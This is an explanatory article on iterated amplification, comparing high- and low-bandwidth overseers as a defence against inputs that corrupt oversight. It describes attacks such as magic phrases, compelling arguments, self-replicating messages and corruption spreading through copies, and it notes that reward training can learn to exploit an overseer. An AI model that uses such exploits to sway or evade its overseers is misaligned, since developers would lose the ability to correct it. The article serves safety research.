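# Low-Bandwidth and High-Bandwidth Overseers in Iterated Amplification

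## What are high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth overseers?

Iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks too hard for any one person to do or judge. The AI researcher Paul Christiano developed it in the second half of the 2010s. The method relies on an overseer, a human or a stand-in for a human, whose decisions define what the trained system should do. The overseer hands parts of a hard task to many assistants, and a model then learns to do the same work faster than the overseer and assistants did together.

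High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight are two versions of iterated amplification that differ in how much of a task the overseer may see. A high-bandwidth overseer reads the whole task, while a low-bandwidth overseer sees only messages from a small, fixed set and passes everything else along unread.

Both versions aim for an AI system that tries to help its users and is competitive, meaning about as capable and as cheap to train as the unaligned system it would replace, whose training gives no assurance that it tries to do what its users want. The requirement to be competitive comes from worries about races. Alex Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, imagined two countries that both know the dangers of advanced AI and still refuse to limit the power of their own systems. Neither would adopt a safe method that produced much weaker systems. In the discussion under his post *Prize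 for probable problems* (2018), Christiano gave rough figures for the extra cost he could accept. He hoped that the overhead, as a share of the total cost, would fall towards zero as systems grew more complex. He would be pessimistic about a fixed overhead of one or ten times the cost of the unaligned system, and would consider the approach doomed if the overhead grew faster than that cost.

William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, summarised the goal as an agent only as capable as some known unaligned learning algorithm. On his reading, Christiano did not claim that the agent would solve every problem a human can solve, never misunderstand a command, or never take a catastrophic action.

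### Amplification, distillation and HCH

Suppose a clinic needs a scanner for eight years and wants to know whether to buy or lease it. The overseer receives this question, or query, and splits it into two subqueries, one about the total cost of buying and one about the total cost of leasing. Each subquery goes to a separate assistant, who splits it again. The assistant on buying asks for the purchase price (400,000) and the yearly upkeep (30,000), and reports 400,000 + 8 × 30,000 = 640,000. The assistant on leasing asks for the installation charge (20,000) and the yearly fee (70,000), and reports 20,000 + 8 × 70,000 = 580,000. The overseer compares the totals and answers that leasing is cheaper.

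In amplification, an overseer solves a task with the help of assistants who each answer subqueries. This is slow, since it can take seven workers (one overseer, two assistants and four more below them) to produce a single answer. To remove the delay, developers use distillation: they collect many queries with the amplified overseer's answers and train one model to produce such answers directly. In the next round, copies of that model serve as the assistants. An overseer planning equipment for forty clinics can now put the whole buy-or-lease question to forty copies, each of which does in one step what used to take seven workers. Repeating amplification and distillation is meant to yield assistants that handle larger and larger tasks.

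In the discussion under *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano compared the cycle to the training of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go and chess. AlphaZero cannot search every line of play, so it searches a small part of the tree, trains a network to imitate the result, and then searches again with the improved network at the ends of the branches.

Copying answers is only part of distillation. Zhu described imitation as a way to get the new model started, and relied mostly on training by reward for safety. The amplified team scores the model's actions, asks it to explain them, and at random intervals examines an explanation in great detail. This works only if the team is stronger than the model. Zhu therefore pictured each round as two steps forward and one step back, with the distilled model better than the old assistant but much weaker than the team that trained it.

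In 2016, Christiano proposed an idealised version of repeated amplification to explore how far it could go. He called it HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". Explaining the idea on the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes said that one model of a good answer is the answer a human would give after more thought and with more resources. HCH makes this definite by letting the human put subquestions to copies of themselves, who can put subquestions to further copies, and so on. In the scanner example, copies of the same person would answer every question in the tree, which could keep branching for as long as the task required.

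Saunders explained that HCH, which nobody proposes to build, is useful for bounding what iterated amplification could accomplish. If an overseer with any number of copies could not do a task, there is little reason to expect a system trained to approximate that overseer to do it. Zhu warned against taking HCH too literally, since a distilled model is a general learner and does not contain a tree of humans. The closest thing to HCH in actual training is the team that forms during amplification.

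HCH also comes in a weak and a strong form. In weak HCH, the copies only send questions down the tree and answers back up. In strong HCH, they can also message one another directly and read and write a shared external memory. Zhu noted in 2018 that most people used "HCH" for the weak form, while Christiano by then meant the strong one. The difference matters for tasks where knowledge has to build up. Zhu gave the example of a human who knows no calculus and must design a rocket. A tree of such people would struggle if each could pass on only an answer to one question. With shared memory, the calculus they work out could accumulate there, and each person would contribute to it like an ant in a colony. Zhu admitted that he did not yet see how the details would work.

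### Saunders's two definitions

The description so far doesn't specify how much each person in the tree may read. In April 2018, Saunders noticed that discussions of Christiano's work contained two different answers, which he named high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight.

His high-bandwidth overseer is a human who has between 15 minutes and a day to process an input. In that time, the overseer may read as much of the input as they can manage, along with the results of any subtasks they delegate. Requests can be in ordinary language and on any subject. The overseer mainly has to try to be helpful.

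His low-bandwidth overseer may process only inputs from a finite set, called the input set. The limit applies to both the original query and the answers to subqueries, so an overseer cannot avoid this limit by asking an assistant to read a document and quote it in full. The overseer may still pass material to other copies without looking at it. The definition doesn't limit thinking time, so a low-bandwidth overseer could think for a day about a five-word message.

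If the scanner's lease runs to thirty pages, a high-bandwidth overseer can open it, read the clauses on early return, send the insurance terms to an assistant and study the reply. A low-bandwidth overseer might see a query like "does [document] allow [action]?" without ever seeing the lease. Each bracket is a pointer, a reference to a message that the overseer can pass on or ask about without reading it. Other overseers would each open only small parts of the lease.

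High-bandwidth oversight is easier to understand and try out than low-bandwidth oversight, and Saunders thought that some version of it could run with 2018 technology. The open question was whether people can break tasks into pieces that fit the time limit. For example, could someone solve a problem from a mathematics textbook in 15 minutes by delegating to people who do not understand the material and who each have only 15 minutes with the book?

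That difficulty is greater with low-bandwidth overseers. If work cannot be divided among people who read freely for an hour, it surely cannot be divided among people who each see only a few words. Saunders suggested that success with high-bandwidth overseers might carry over to low-bandwidth ones if each 15-minute piece of work could itself be broken into pieces small enough for the input set. This is a general hope that has to be tested on particular tasks.

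### Adding numbers one column at a time

Addition can be broken into steps small enough for a low-bandwidth overseer. The overseer's only job is to take two decimal digits and the carry from the column to the right, then return the digit to write down and the carry to send left. Each digit has ten possible values and the carry is 0 or 1, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible inputs.

Three such overseers can add 478 and 356:

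| Column | Overseer sees | Sum | Writes | Carries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8, 6, carry 0 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Tens | 7, 5, carry 1 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 4, 3, carry 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The answer is 834, and none of the three overseers ever saw 478, 356 or 834. Adding longer numbers takes more overseers, but each one still handles the same 200 possible inputs. A chain of twenty overseers can add any two twenty-digit numbers, and there are 10⁴⁰ ordered pairs of those if leading zeros count.

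Since there are only 200 cases, someone could ask the overseer about all of them beforehand. At half a minute each, this would take less than two hours. The answers would form a table of 200 rows, which could replace the overseer because anyone could look up the two digits and the carry to find the result. A chain of these tables would add numbers exactly as the chain of people did.

Saunders concluded that a lookup table of the human's responses can in principle replace a low-bandwidth human, whatever the finite set of inputs contains. So anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could accomplish a task should also doubt that many low-bandwidth humans could. Filling in every row by hand would take many working lifetimes for the much larger input sets that Christiano discussed, so there the table is a way of thinking about what the overseer can contribute. Because a table could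 replace the overseer, no argument can rely on the overseer being a wise person who will see the whole situation and know what to do.

The equivalence depends on each overseer having no memory of earlier inputs. A person who remembers the previous column has in effect received two inputs, and there are 200 × 200 = 40,000 possible pairs. With three columns, there are eight million possible sequences. If memory can build up without limit, the overseer's behaviour no longer fits in a table of fixed size, even though every message came from the approved set. Variation between good and bad days is less of a problem, since a row can list several answers with a probability for each.

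The table also requires people to do the thinking in advance. A high-bandwidth overseer can work out an approach to a strange request when it arrives, but low-bandwidth overseers need the approach to be already contained in the rows and the way they fit together. In the adding example, somebody had to know beforehand that columns go from right to left and that a carry is enough to connect them. Saunders therefore thought "AI learns to reason from humans" described the low-bandwidth version poorly. In his account, humans first figure out how to reason explicitly, and the AI then learns from that explicit reasoning.

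No overseer holds the long numbers in this example, so storage outside the overseers must hold them and deliver the right digits for each column. Pointers make this possible without increasing how much any overseer sees. An overseer receives the message "add [x] and [y], carry 0", where the brackets mark pointers, and asks for the last digit of each number. The storage returns 8 and 6. The overseer writes 4 into the result and sends the next overseer "add [rest of x] and [rest of y], carry 1". That message looks the same however many digits remain, because the brackets hide both the contents and the length. With two carry values and a hundred digit combinations, there are the same 200 cases as before, plus a signal for the end of the numbers.

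The scheme needs pointers at the top level, where the overseer must return the whole sum to the user. Under Saunders's definition, an answer from a subquery counts as an input, so an overseer who had to read a twenty-digit total before passing it on would need an input set of 10²⁰ members for that step alone. With a pointer, the overseer receives "[sum]" and forwards it to the user without reading the total.

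A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has the same design. A short fixed table of rules acts on one symbol at a time, and an unlimited tape holds everything else. In a comment on *Prize for probable problems*, eric_langlois observed that overseers who work through pointers, in the procedure Christiano called meta-execution, could imitate any such machine by keeping the tape's contents behind one pointer and the reading head's position behind another. So a narrow view doesn't limit what a group can compute, given enough storage and steps. Langlois meant this as a warning, because a group that can carry out any computation might also carry out one that an attacker wrote into its input. The result also doesn't show whether anyone could write the rows for work such as giving advice, which has no method as explicit as column addition.

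### Where the distinction came from

The high-bandwidth overseer is the older idea. It is a person who works on a task for up to a day and can call on assistants, a picture Saunders formed from his general impression of many of Christiano's posts. In October 2016, Christiano wrote about security amplification, the problem of combining agents into a group so that inputs that cause consistent failure become harder to find. He suggested that each agent look at small parts of an input in isolation. His later essay "Universality and Security Amplification" extended this to an overseer who could respond only to a limited set of simple queries, which Saunders came to call the low-bandwidth overseer.

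Wei Dai, a persistent critic of the proposal in online discussions, argued that this move has a drawback, because people can use some of their knowledge only when they see a whole task, and that may include their knowledge of how to be helpful. In March 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and *Prize for probable problems* records the results. Half the money went to Wei Dai, for his post and the surrounding discussion on the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces. (An agent is corrigible if it tries to help the user and to keep the user informed and in control.) Saunders received $2,000 for clearly explaining a design constraint that would make people less optimistic about the scheme. Participants in the same discussion were already shortening Saunders's terms to "HBO" and "LBO", for high- and low-bandwidth oversight.

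The labels mattered because people had been judging one version by the merits of the other. On Saunders's reading, Christiano thought the low-bandwidth version was the most likely to work, so a reader who found the plan plausible after picturing capable humans reading freely could not count Christiano's optimism as further evidence. Saunders presented this as his own understanding of Christiano's views and acknowledged that it could be mistaken. He also reported that Christiano had not entirely given up on high-bandwidth overseers, because special training of the distilled model against its worst cases might make the system secure even if the overseer was not. The FAQ that Zhu published that July, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, refers readers to Saunders's section on the low-bandwidth overseer in its list of major open problems.

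A low-bandwidth overseer can still receive a harmful input, despite a common misreading that the restriction rules this out by definition. A finite set can contain harmful inputs. Suppose the person who filled in the adding table wrote 5 instead of 6 in the row for 7, 8 and carry 1. Every sum that uses this row will be wrong, but because the table is small, a checker can find the error by reading its 200 rows. Someone who adds twenty-digit numbers whole might fail on a single pair out of 10⁴⁰, and no amount of checking would be likely to find that error.

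Christiano was worried about inputs that cause worse failures than arithmetic mistakes. In this literature, an attack is any input that makes an overseer stop cooperating, whether or not anyone designed it to. A misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat might be one. The hope is that few if any attacks are simple enough to fit in a small set of inputs. Saunders described the proposal as first limiting the inputs, then using various techniques to verify that the overseer is not open to attack on any that remain. A participant in the discussion under *Prize for probable problems* described the second step as red-teaming over the set of possible inputs, which means having people deliberately search the set for inputs that make an overseer fail.

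## Why would showing each overseer less protect the system?

Iterated amplification may use thousands or millions of copies of the same overseer. A message that corrupts one copy will probably corrupt any other copy that reads it. Christiano hoped that overseers who see only small pieces of a task would never see the whole of such a message, so an attacker would have to work much harder to take over the group than one person.

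### How corruption spreads

Suppose the thirty-page lease in the scanner example contains a paragraph so persuasive that anyone who reads it recommends leasing, whatever the cost. A high-bandwidth overseer who reads the lease will recommend leasing, and so will a second overseer who opens it to check the recommendation. The first overseer might also quote the paragraph to assistants who never opened the lease. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders described how an attack in the input, or simple chance, could corrupt one agent, which then tries to spread the attack to others.

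Distillation carries the weakness into the next round, because a model that imitates an overseer well will also fail on the inputs that make the overseer fail. Training by reward makes this worse because, as *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* points out, exploiting the overseer becomes part of the training objective when the overseer's feedback trains the model. If a confusing explanation earns a higher score than a correct one, training will favour confusing explanations, even if nobody intends it.

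Random corruption also becomes likely in a large system. If each call to an overseer independently has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption, the chance of at least one corrupted overseer in n calls is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

| Calls | Chance of at least one corrupted overseer |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

If every overseer consults ten others, a tree with six levels of delegation contains 1,111,111 overseers. One corrupted overseer won't always ruin the final answer, since others may notice the mistake or not need that part of the work. The danger is greater if the answer depends on the corrupted step, or if the overseer can pass the corruption on to others.

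### Why voting does not stop an attack

Christiano treated random lapses and attacks as separate problems. Reliability amplification is for random lapses. He imagined a person who feels an urge to do harm on one day in a million, and asked how to combine such people into a group that fails on only one day in a billion.

In his basic scheme, three agents talk, each proposes an action, and each votes for all the proposals they approve of. The group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If each agent has a 1% chance of acting badly, the chance that at least two do so is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The rest of the time, at least two good agents are present and can outvote a bad one if they recognise each other's proposals as good.

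Voting among agents may not always prevent failures. Christiano gave the example of a task with 99 good answers and one bad answer, where each agent picks an answer at random. If the agents with good answers cannot agree, voting cannot bring the failure rate below 1%. An unaligned agent who is much smarter than the other two could also steer them towards failures too subtle for them to notice.

Voting works very well when every step has one right answer and the errors are random. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a language model solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model chose one move, and the system sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other.

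If the model picks the right move with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, a move that leads by k votes is right with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). At an error rate of one in a thousand moves, a run without voting would very probably fail within 5,000 moves. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a billion, and the full run finished without a mistake.

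That result depended on errors that rarely coincided. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sample moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. In the full run, a few moves needed many more votes than the rest, and one took 18 rounds. The system also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, so the first two votes were both wrong on fewer moves.

An attack can make overseers err together, since ten copies of an overseer that read the same persuasive argument may all vote for it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates that a panel of n judges provides as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. The paper's ten language-model judges had a correlation of 0.21, so they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three models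 from different companies were more accurate, but their correlation was 0.56, so they provided only about as much as 1.4. If an attack sways every copy of an overseer, ρ is 1 and any number of copies provides only as much evidence as one.

Shared mistakes can even make a majority vote less accurate than a single good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote of 15 models on legal questions. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

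All of these were ordinary mistakes by different models, so the studies don't show how often an attack would sway every copy of one overseer. Closely related models do seem to share more errors. Hossain and colleagues found error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models.

### Christiano's three cases

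Security amplification is meant to address inputs that make an overseer fail consistently. In 2016, Christiano considered three such inputs and asked whether meta-execution, in which nobody reads the whole task, could make them harder to use. He wanted the defence to work even if the overseers didn't know their own weaknesses, because an attacker might be smarter than them.

In his first case, an agent fails whenever it sees the magic phrase "not playing solitaire", perhaps for no reason anyone understands. Under meta-execution, an overseer who has to process a sentence containing it sees only "the sentence with list of words [x]". Other copies each look at one word, and further copies combine the meanings through pointers. The group can work out that somebody is not doing a certain activity without any member reading the three words together.

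The attacker can no longer just put the phrase in the input. They have to get the overseers to write the phrase to one another, and the overseers can vary their wording at random to make this difficult. The phrase may still appear by chance in a long computation, but reliability amplification could deal with that, because the phrase would not appear every time. Christiano accepted that the method could not help an agent that fails on a common phrase like "one more".

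The second case was an unreasonably compelling argument, one that persuades people whether or not its conclusion is true. Separating the words does not help here, because someone eventually has to judge the argument. Christiano suggested judging it more abstractly, with queries like "does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" The overseers could then ask whether the steps that led them to accept the conclusion should have persuaded them. If a step was misleading, they could break it down further.

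But the description of the steps might be misleading too. An argument could persuade the overseers, a summary of their reasoning could persuade the people who check it, and a summary of that check could persuade the next group. Christiano called an argument that passes every level of checking a fixed point. If one existed, attacking the system would never be harder than finding that argument, no matter how many more rounds of amplification were added.

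Christiano had trouble thinking of a plausible example. He suspected that if an argument survived every check, people would be accepting it for reasons they endorsed. This is only partly reassuring, because the same kind of overseer checks the argument at every level. If the overseers all trust a certain kind of bad reasoning, they may approve it each time. Christiano thought the method was much more likely to fail in a simpler way, because overseers would be unable to judge arguments in pieces and would have to read them directly.

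His third case was an attack that exploits a faulty intuition. People can answer some questions in twenty seconds without being able to explain how. Most of these answers may be sound, but some questions, such as a thought experiment about simulations and torture, might make someone panic and answer irrationally. An attacker could design a task so that its result depended on that one reaction.

The overseers could respond by asking the question in many randomly varied forms and comparing the answers with reactions to similar cases. They could also look for reasons why intuition might be unreliable here, and treat the reaction as one piece of evidence among others. If the reaction persisted after these checks, Christiano was unsure why anyone should call it a vulnerability, though he did not think people should necessarily feel comfortable.

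Christiano offered the three cases as reasons for hope and called the discussion vague and intuitive. He wrote in a later note that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that meta-execution could not work on its own.

### The argument step by step

A round of security amplification is useful only if it multiplies the attacker's work. Over 20 rounds, doubling the work each time makes an attack about a million times harder, while adding the amount the attack originally took makes it only 21 times harder.

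Christiano later gave a more explicit argument for how this could happen. It has five premises:

1. The overseers have a procedure for breaking queries into pieces.
2. There is a suitable measure of how complex a query is, based on how rarely it would come up in random sampling.
3. The procedure breaks every query above some basic level of complexity into strictly simpler pieces.
4. All queries at the basic level are safe, because even the simplest attack on one person is more complex than they are.
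5. If every member of the group behaves corrigibly, the group does too.

If someone sends the group an input complex enough to corrupt a person, the overseers break it into pieces too simple to corrupt anyone. Each member keeps cooperating, so by the fifth premise the group does too. The simplest attack on the group must therefore be more complex than the simplest attack on one person. Developers can then build a group out of such groups and repeat the process until no attacker could produce a complex enough attack.

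A small input set supports the fourth premise because people can search it for attacks before they use the system. The fifth premise is harder to test, since someone could check every possible message to each overseer and still not know what the overseers will do together.

### How a good group can go wrong

In the column-addition example, every row of the adding table can be correct while the final sum is wrong. If the procedure starts with the left column, sends each carry to the right, and drops the last one, 478 + 356 gives 725 instead of 834. Each overseer has added the digits correctly, but whoever designed the procedure has made a mistake.

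Wei Dai raised this problem in an exchange with Christiano. He compared meta-execution to programming, because someone has to break each task into subtasks and can make mistakes doing so. Showing each overseer less could therefore protect them from harmful messages but add bugs that would not arise if one person read the whole task.

Christiano also worried about patterns that spread through the group. Suppose an overseer ends an answer with the advice "repeat this paragraph in every answer you write". Anyone who follows the advice passes it on, so it can become common even if it does nothing for the user. Over a long computation, the messages and habits that spread best tend to accumulate, and Christiano feared that some could become powerful agents with goals of their own. He thought that applying security and reliability amplification to whole groups would probably solve this, but he called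 the situation "complicated and confusing" and lacked the tools to analyse it.

A group could also end up pursuing the wrong goal through a series of innocent-looking steps. For example, it might work out the user's values and then separately look for the action that best satisfies them. Christiano did not expect sensible overseers to avoid this without a better theory of corrigibility. One reader of his essay described the plan as a bureaucracy of many well-behaved agents and doubted that the bureaucracy would behave well.

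In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected more broadly that he could not see any single concrete version of the scheme in which all the parts worked together. He also thought that some of Christiano's answers to one difficulty made others worse. The low-bandwidth overseer may be an example. Smaller messages are easier to check, but they leave more of the work to the procedure that connects them, where Wei Dai expected new bugs.

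Even if all five premises hold, the method removes only flaws that came from the human. Distilling the group into a model can introduce new flaws, and the model may not be able to represent a fully secure way of behaving. Christiano added that security amplification alone cannot protect overseers from the model they are training. They also need a way to understand what the model is doing.

### How easily can AI text sway people?

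In recent experiments, AI systems changed people's opinions more than skilled humans did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, talked by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

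Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than the control conversation did. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, although the debaters had helped choose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders.

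In the fourth experiment, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either an AI system or a professional fundraiser. Compared with the control group, the AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

One experiment bears on how much an overseer should read. The AI systems normally wrote about 294 words per message and replied almost at once. Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of them to the debaters' message length and speed, about 50 words every minute and a half. These systems' lead over debaters with extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero, and their factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

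This is some evidence that limiting the flow of text limits its influence. However, the slower systems were still as persuasive as coached champions, and a 50-word message is longer than most of what a low-bandwidth overseer would see. The experiment changed both length and speed, so it cannot separate their effects.

This kind of persuasion is very different from corruption. Participants changed their views on ordinary political questions or gave away part of a £1 bonus, and nobody tried to make them betray a person they were working for. They were online volunteers, while Christiano imagined a careful overseer briefed about possible attacks. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. There was no detectable effect on new donations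 after about four and a half months.

However, an attack on an overseer might succeed without lastingly changing its mind, if it got the overseer to approve one harmful answer. An attacker could also try many messages and reuse the best one on every copy of the overseer. The participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up. The experiments make it more plausible that text could mislead a high-bandwidth overseer, but they do not show that any message could reliably turn one against the user.

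### Other ways to protect a high-bandwidth overseer

Developers could also let overseers read everything and rely on worst-case training to secure the distilled model, an option Christiano had left open. One form of worst-case training is adversarial training, in which people or programs look for inputs that make the model fail and developers then train it on them.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* tried this on a language model that was supposed to continue stories without describing injuries. A second model filtered the continuations. People used a special tool to find injuries that the filter missed, and it was then trained to catch them. Whether anyone got hurt is a fairly clear question, but for a general assistant, someone has to decide what counts as a failure across every kind of task. An attack that misleads the overseer could also mislead the person making that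 decision.

Adversarial training also doesn't guarantee that people have found every dangerous input. Christiano considered worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons his wider approach to alignment might be impossible.

Another suggestion was to keep the model close to an imitation of the overseer, so that reward training has less room to exploit the overseer's weaknesses. Christiano thought developers would have to fix those weaknesses anyway. To stay competitive, a system must be able to search many possible actions for the one that scores best, and such a search can also find actions that score well only because the overseer misjudged them. Wei Dai replied that a search run by the overseer is likely to be safer than one run by the training process, since the overseer knows the situation and can decide how many actions to consider and which kinds to avoid.

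Saunders also suggested in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that people could use high-bandwidth oversight temporarily, for limited tasks, while they developed something more secure. Fewer calls would mean fewer chances for random corruption, but limiting use would protect less against a deliberate attack, which might succeed with only one reader. Saunders thought this plan would benefit greatly from ways to predict how far the system could grow before it failed.

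## How small must a query be to be safe?

A message's length is a poor guide to its danger. Christiano's magic phrase, "not playing solitaire", has three words, while a routine question about a scanner's price and upkeep may have twenty. He therefore measured a query by how rarely it would come up if a well-meaning person picked queries at random.

### Complexity as rarity

A person who has to name a random query might type random letters, ask about something that happened last week, or sort all possible questions into groups and toss a coin to choose between them. Christiano imagined a process that picks at random among all such strategies, leaving out only the actively malicious ones. He wrote µ(Q) for the chance that this process produces the query Q, and defined the complexity of Q as:

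k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

Complexity is in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and each extra bit makes a query half as likely to come up. A query that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that comes up once in about a million draws has 20.

On this measure, a short query can be more complex than a longer one. Even a person who typed only random eight-letter strings would produce any particular string just once in 26⁸ tries on average, so its complexity is at least 38 bits. "What year is it?" is longer but simpler, because people ask it far more often.

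An attacker may have several messages that would work. To cover this case, Christiano defined the complexity of any way of choosing queries, η, as the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) for any query Q. Suppose 1,000 messages would corrupt an overseer, and each has a complexity of 50 bits. Choosing among them with equal probability has a complexity of only about 40 bits, because finding any one of the thousand by chance is about a thousand times more likely than finding a particular one.

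In Christiano's notation, k⁰ is the complexity of the foundational queries, which overseers cannot break down further, and kᴬ is the complexity of the simplest attack on one person. His argument requires kᴬ to be greater than k⁰, and every query more complex than k⁰ to be divisible into strictly simpler ones.

Suppose kᴬ is 40 bits. If k⁰ is 20 bits, the overseers can keep splitting a 60-bit message until every piece is below 40 bits, where no attacks exist. If k⁰ is 45 bits, they may have to stop while some pieces are still complex enough to be attacks.

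### When a piece is simpler than the whole

Complexity here means how rarely the random process produces a query, so a piece of a query is not necessarily simpler than the whole. To link the complexity of the two, Christiano designed the process so that half of the time it generates a random query and returns one of the subqueries that arise in answering it.

Suppose the subquery Q′ can arise from several parent queries, Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and each parent has N subqueries. To reach Q′ through the parent Qᵢ, the process must choose the special strategy (a chance of ½), produce Qᵢ (a chance of µ(Qᵢ)), and then pick Q′ from the N subqueries (a chance of 1/N). Multiplying these chances and adding up over all the parents gives Σµ(Qᵢ)/2N. The process might also produce Q′ in some other way, so:

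µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qᵢ)/2N

Q′ is therefore simpler than a parent whenever that parent has at most 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the parents. In other words, someone who sees only the subquery must have no better than a 1 in 2N chance of guessing which query it came from. If N is 16, that chance is 1 in 32, or 1 in 2⁵, so the subquery must discard about 5 bits of information about its parent.

For example, suppose that 100 parents, each with probability p, can lead to the same subquery, and each parent has 16 subqueries. The subquery's probability is then more than 100p/32, or 3.125p, so it is at least 1.6 bits simpler than each parent. With only 20 parents, the formula gives 0.625p, which is too low to show that the subquery is simpler.

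Christiano's example was "when did [a] happen?", which could arise from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. Column addition is a much better example. If all pairs of three-digit numbers are equally likely, with leading zeros allowed, the message "7, 5, carry 1" comes up in the tens column of 4,500 different sums. Each sum has three subqueries, so the message is at least 4,500/6 = 750 times as probable as any one of those sums.

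Copying text does much worse, because splitting a task simplifies it only if the pieces leave out what is distinctive about the whole. If an overseer pastes the lease's persuasive paragraph into a subquery, anyone who reads the subquery can tell where it came from. With one parent and 16 subqueries, the formula allows the subquery to be almost 5 bits more complex than the parent.

Christiano gave two reasons to expect larger reductions than the formula guarantees. The queries that reach the system will themselves vary at random, which in effect adds more possible parents. A subquery may also be so ordinary that people would often think of it without starting from any parent.

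Even so, "strictly simpler" is a weak requirement. If every split removed 1.6 bits, a 60-bit query would need 13 levels of splitting to fall below 40 bits. With 16 subqueries at each split, the tree would end in 16¹³ queries, or about 4.5 quadrillion. Distillation could avoid much of this computation, but practical overseers would probably need splits that discard many more bits.

Christiano wrote of this definition, "There's no way that this is the right definition to use," though he expected that people could find a better one. He thought an important ingredient would be a way of splitting tasks that links even a small set of subqueries to many possible parents. Mathematicians call a network with this kind of property a small-set expander. Messages can be hard to find in many different ways, and in 2016 he had written that security amplification needs only some notion of this difficulty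 that rises substantially with each round.

### What 10⁸ and 10³⁰ look like

Christiano estimated how many random queries someone could draw before finding an attack on an unaided human, whom he imagined as a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher aware of every danger anyone could think of. He felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ queries would contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" assuming the same for numbers like 10³⁰, but did not know where in between attacks would start to appear. He based these estimates on intuition and offered no data.

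The range is 26.6 to 99.7 bits. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders treated the two numbers as sizes of an input set and converted them into text and images. The table compares his figures with the largest whole number of units that fits.

| Kind of input | Bits per unit | Fits in 10⁸ | Fits in 10³⁰ | Saunders's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit greyscale pixels | 4 | 6 | 24 | 6 to 24 |
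| Lowercase letters | 4.7 | 5 | 21 | 5 to 20 |
| Words from a list of 10,000 | 13.3 | 2 | 7 | 2 to 7 |
| Words of typical English | 2.6 | 10 | 38 | 10 to 38 |

The figures for pixels and listed words are exact. 10³⁰ is enough for 21 letters, not 20, unless a space counts as a 27th letter.

The figures for typical English hold only if each word carries about 2.6 bits, an assumption Saunders did not state. That is equivalent to choosing each word from six equally likely candidates, which seems low for anything but very predictable text. At 5 bits a word, or 32 candidates, the range would shrink to between 5 and 19 words.

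Even at 2.6 bits a word, the 50-word messages in the persuasion experiments would take about 130 bits, which is above Christiano's range.

### Random samples and fixed sets

Christiano's numbers are counts of draws from a random process, not of members of a fixed vocabulary. But probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 10⁸ queries can each have a probability of 10⁻⁸ or higher. A limit of 26.6 bits therefore defines a finite input set with no more than 10⁸ members. That set contains the most common queries, whatever their length, rather than every string of five letters or every pair of words.

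The message "does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" has four visible words. Four arbitrary words from a list of 10,000 would take 53 bits, twice the limit. But if the random process produces this message once in a thousand draws, its complexity is only 10 bits. A meaningless string like "qzxvk" could have a much higher complexity, because a person choosing queries at random might almost never produce it, although it would be included in a set of all five-letter strings.

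A fixed set is also easier to check, because a tester can try every member once. Random draws repeat common queries and miss many rare ones, so finding no attacks only limits how common they are likely to be. If 10⁸ independent draws contain no attack, the tester can be 95% confident that attacks make up fewer than 3 in 10⁸ draws. A system that makes 10¹² calls on similar queries could still receive up to 30,000 attacks.

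The queries may also change, because later rounds of amplification handle larger tasks and may produce messages that nobody would have thought of during the search. Christiano accepted that developers need a guarantee about queries they cannot yet sample. A fixed input set helps because overseers in the first and last rounds see messages from the same list.

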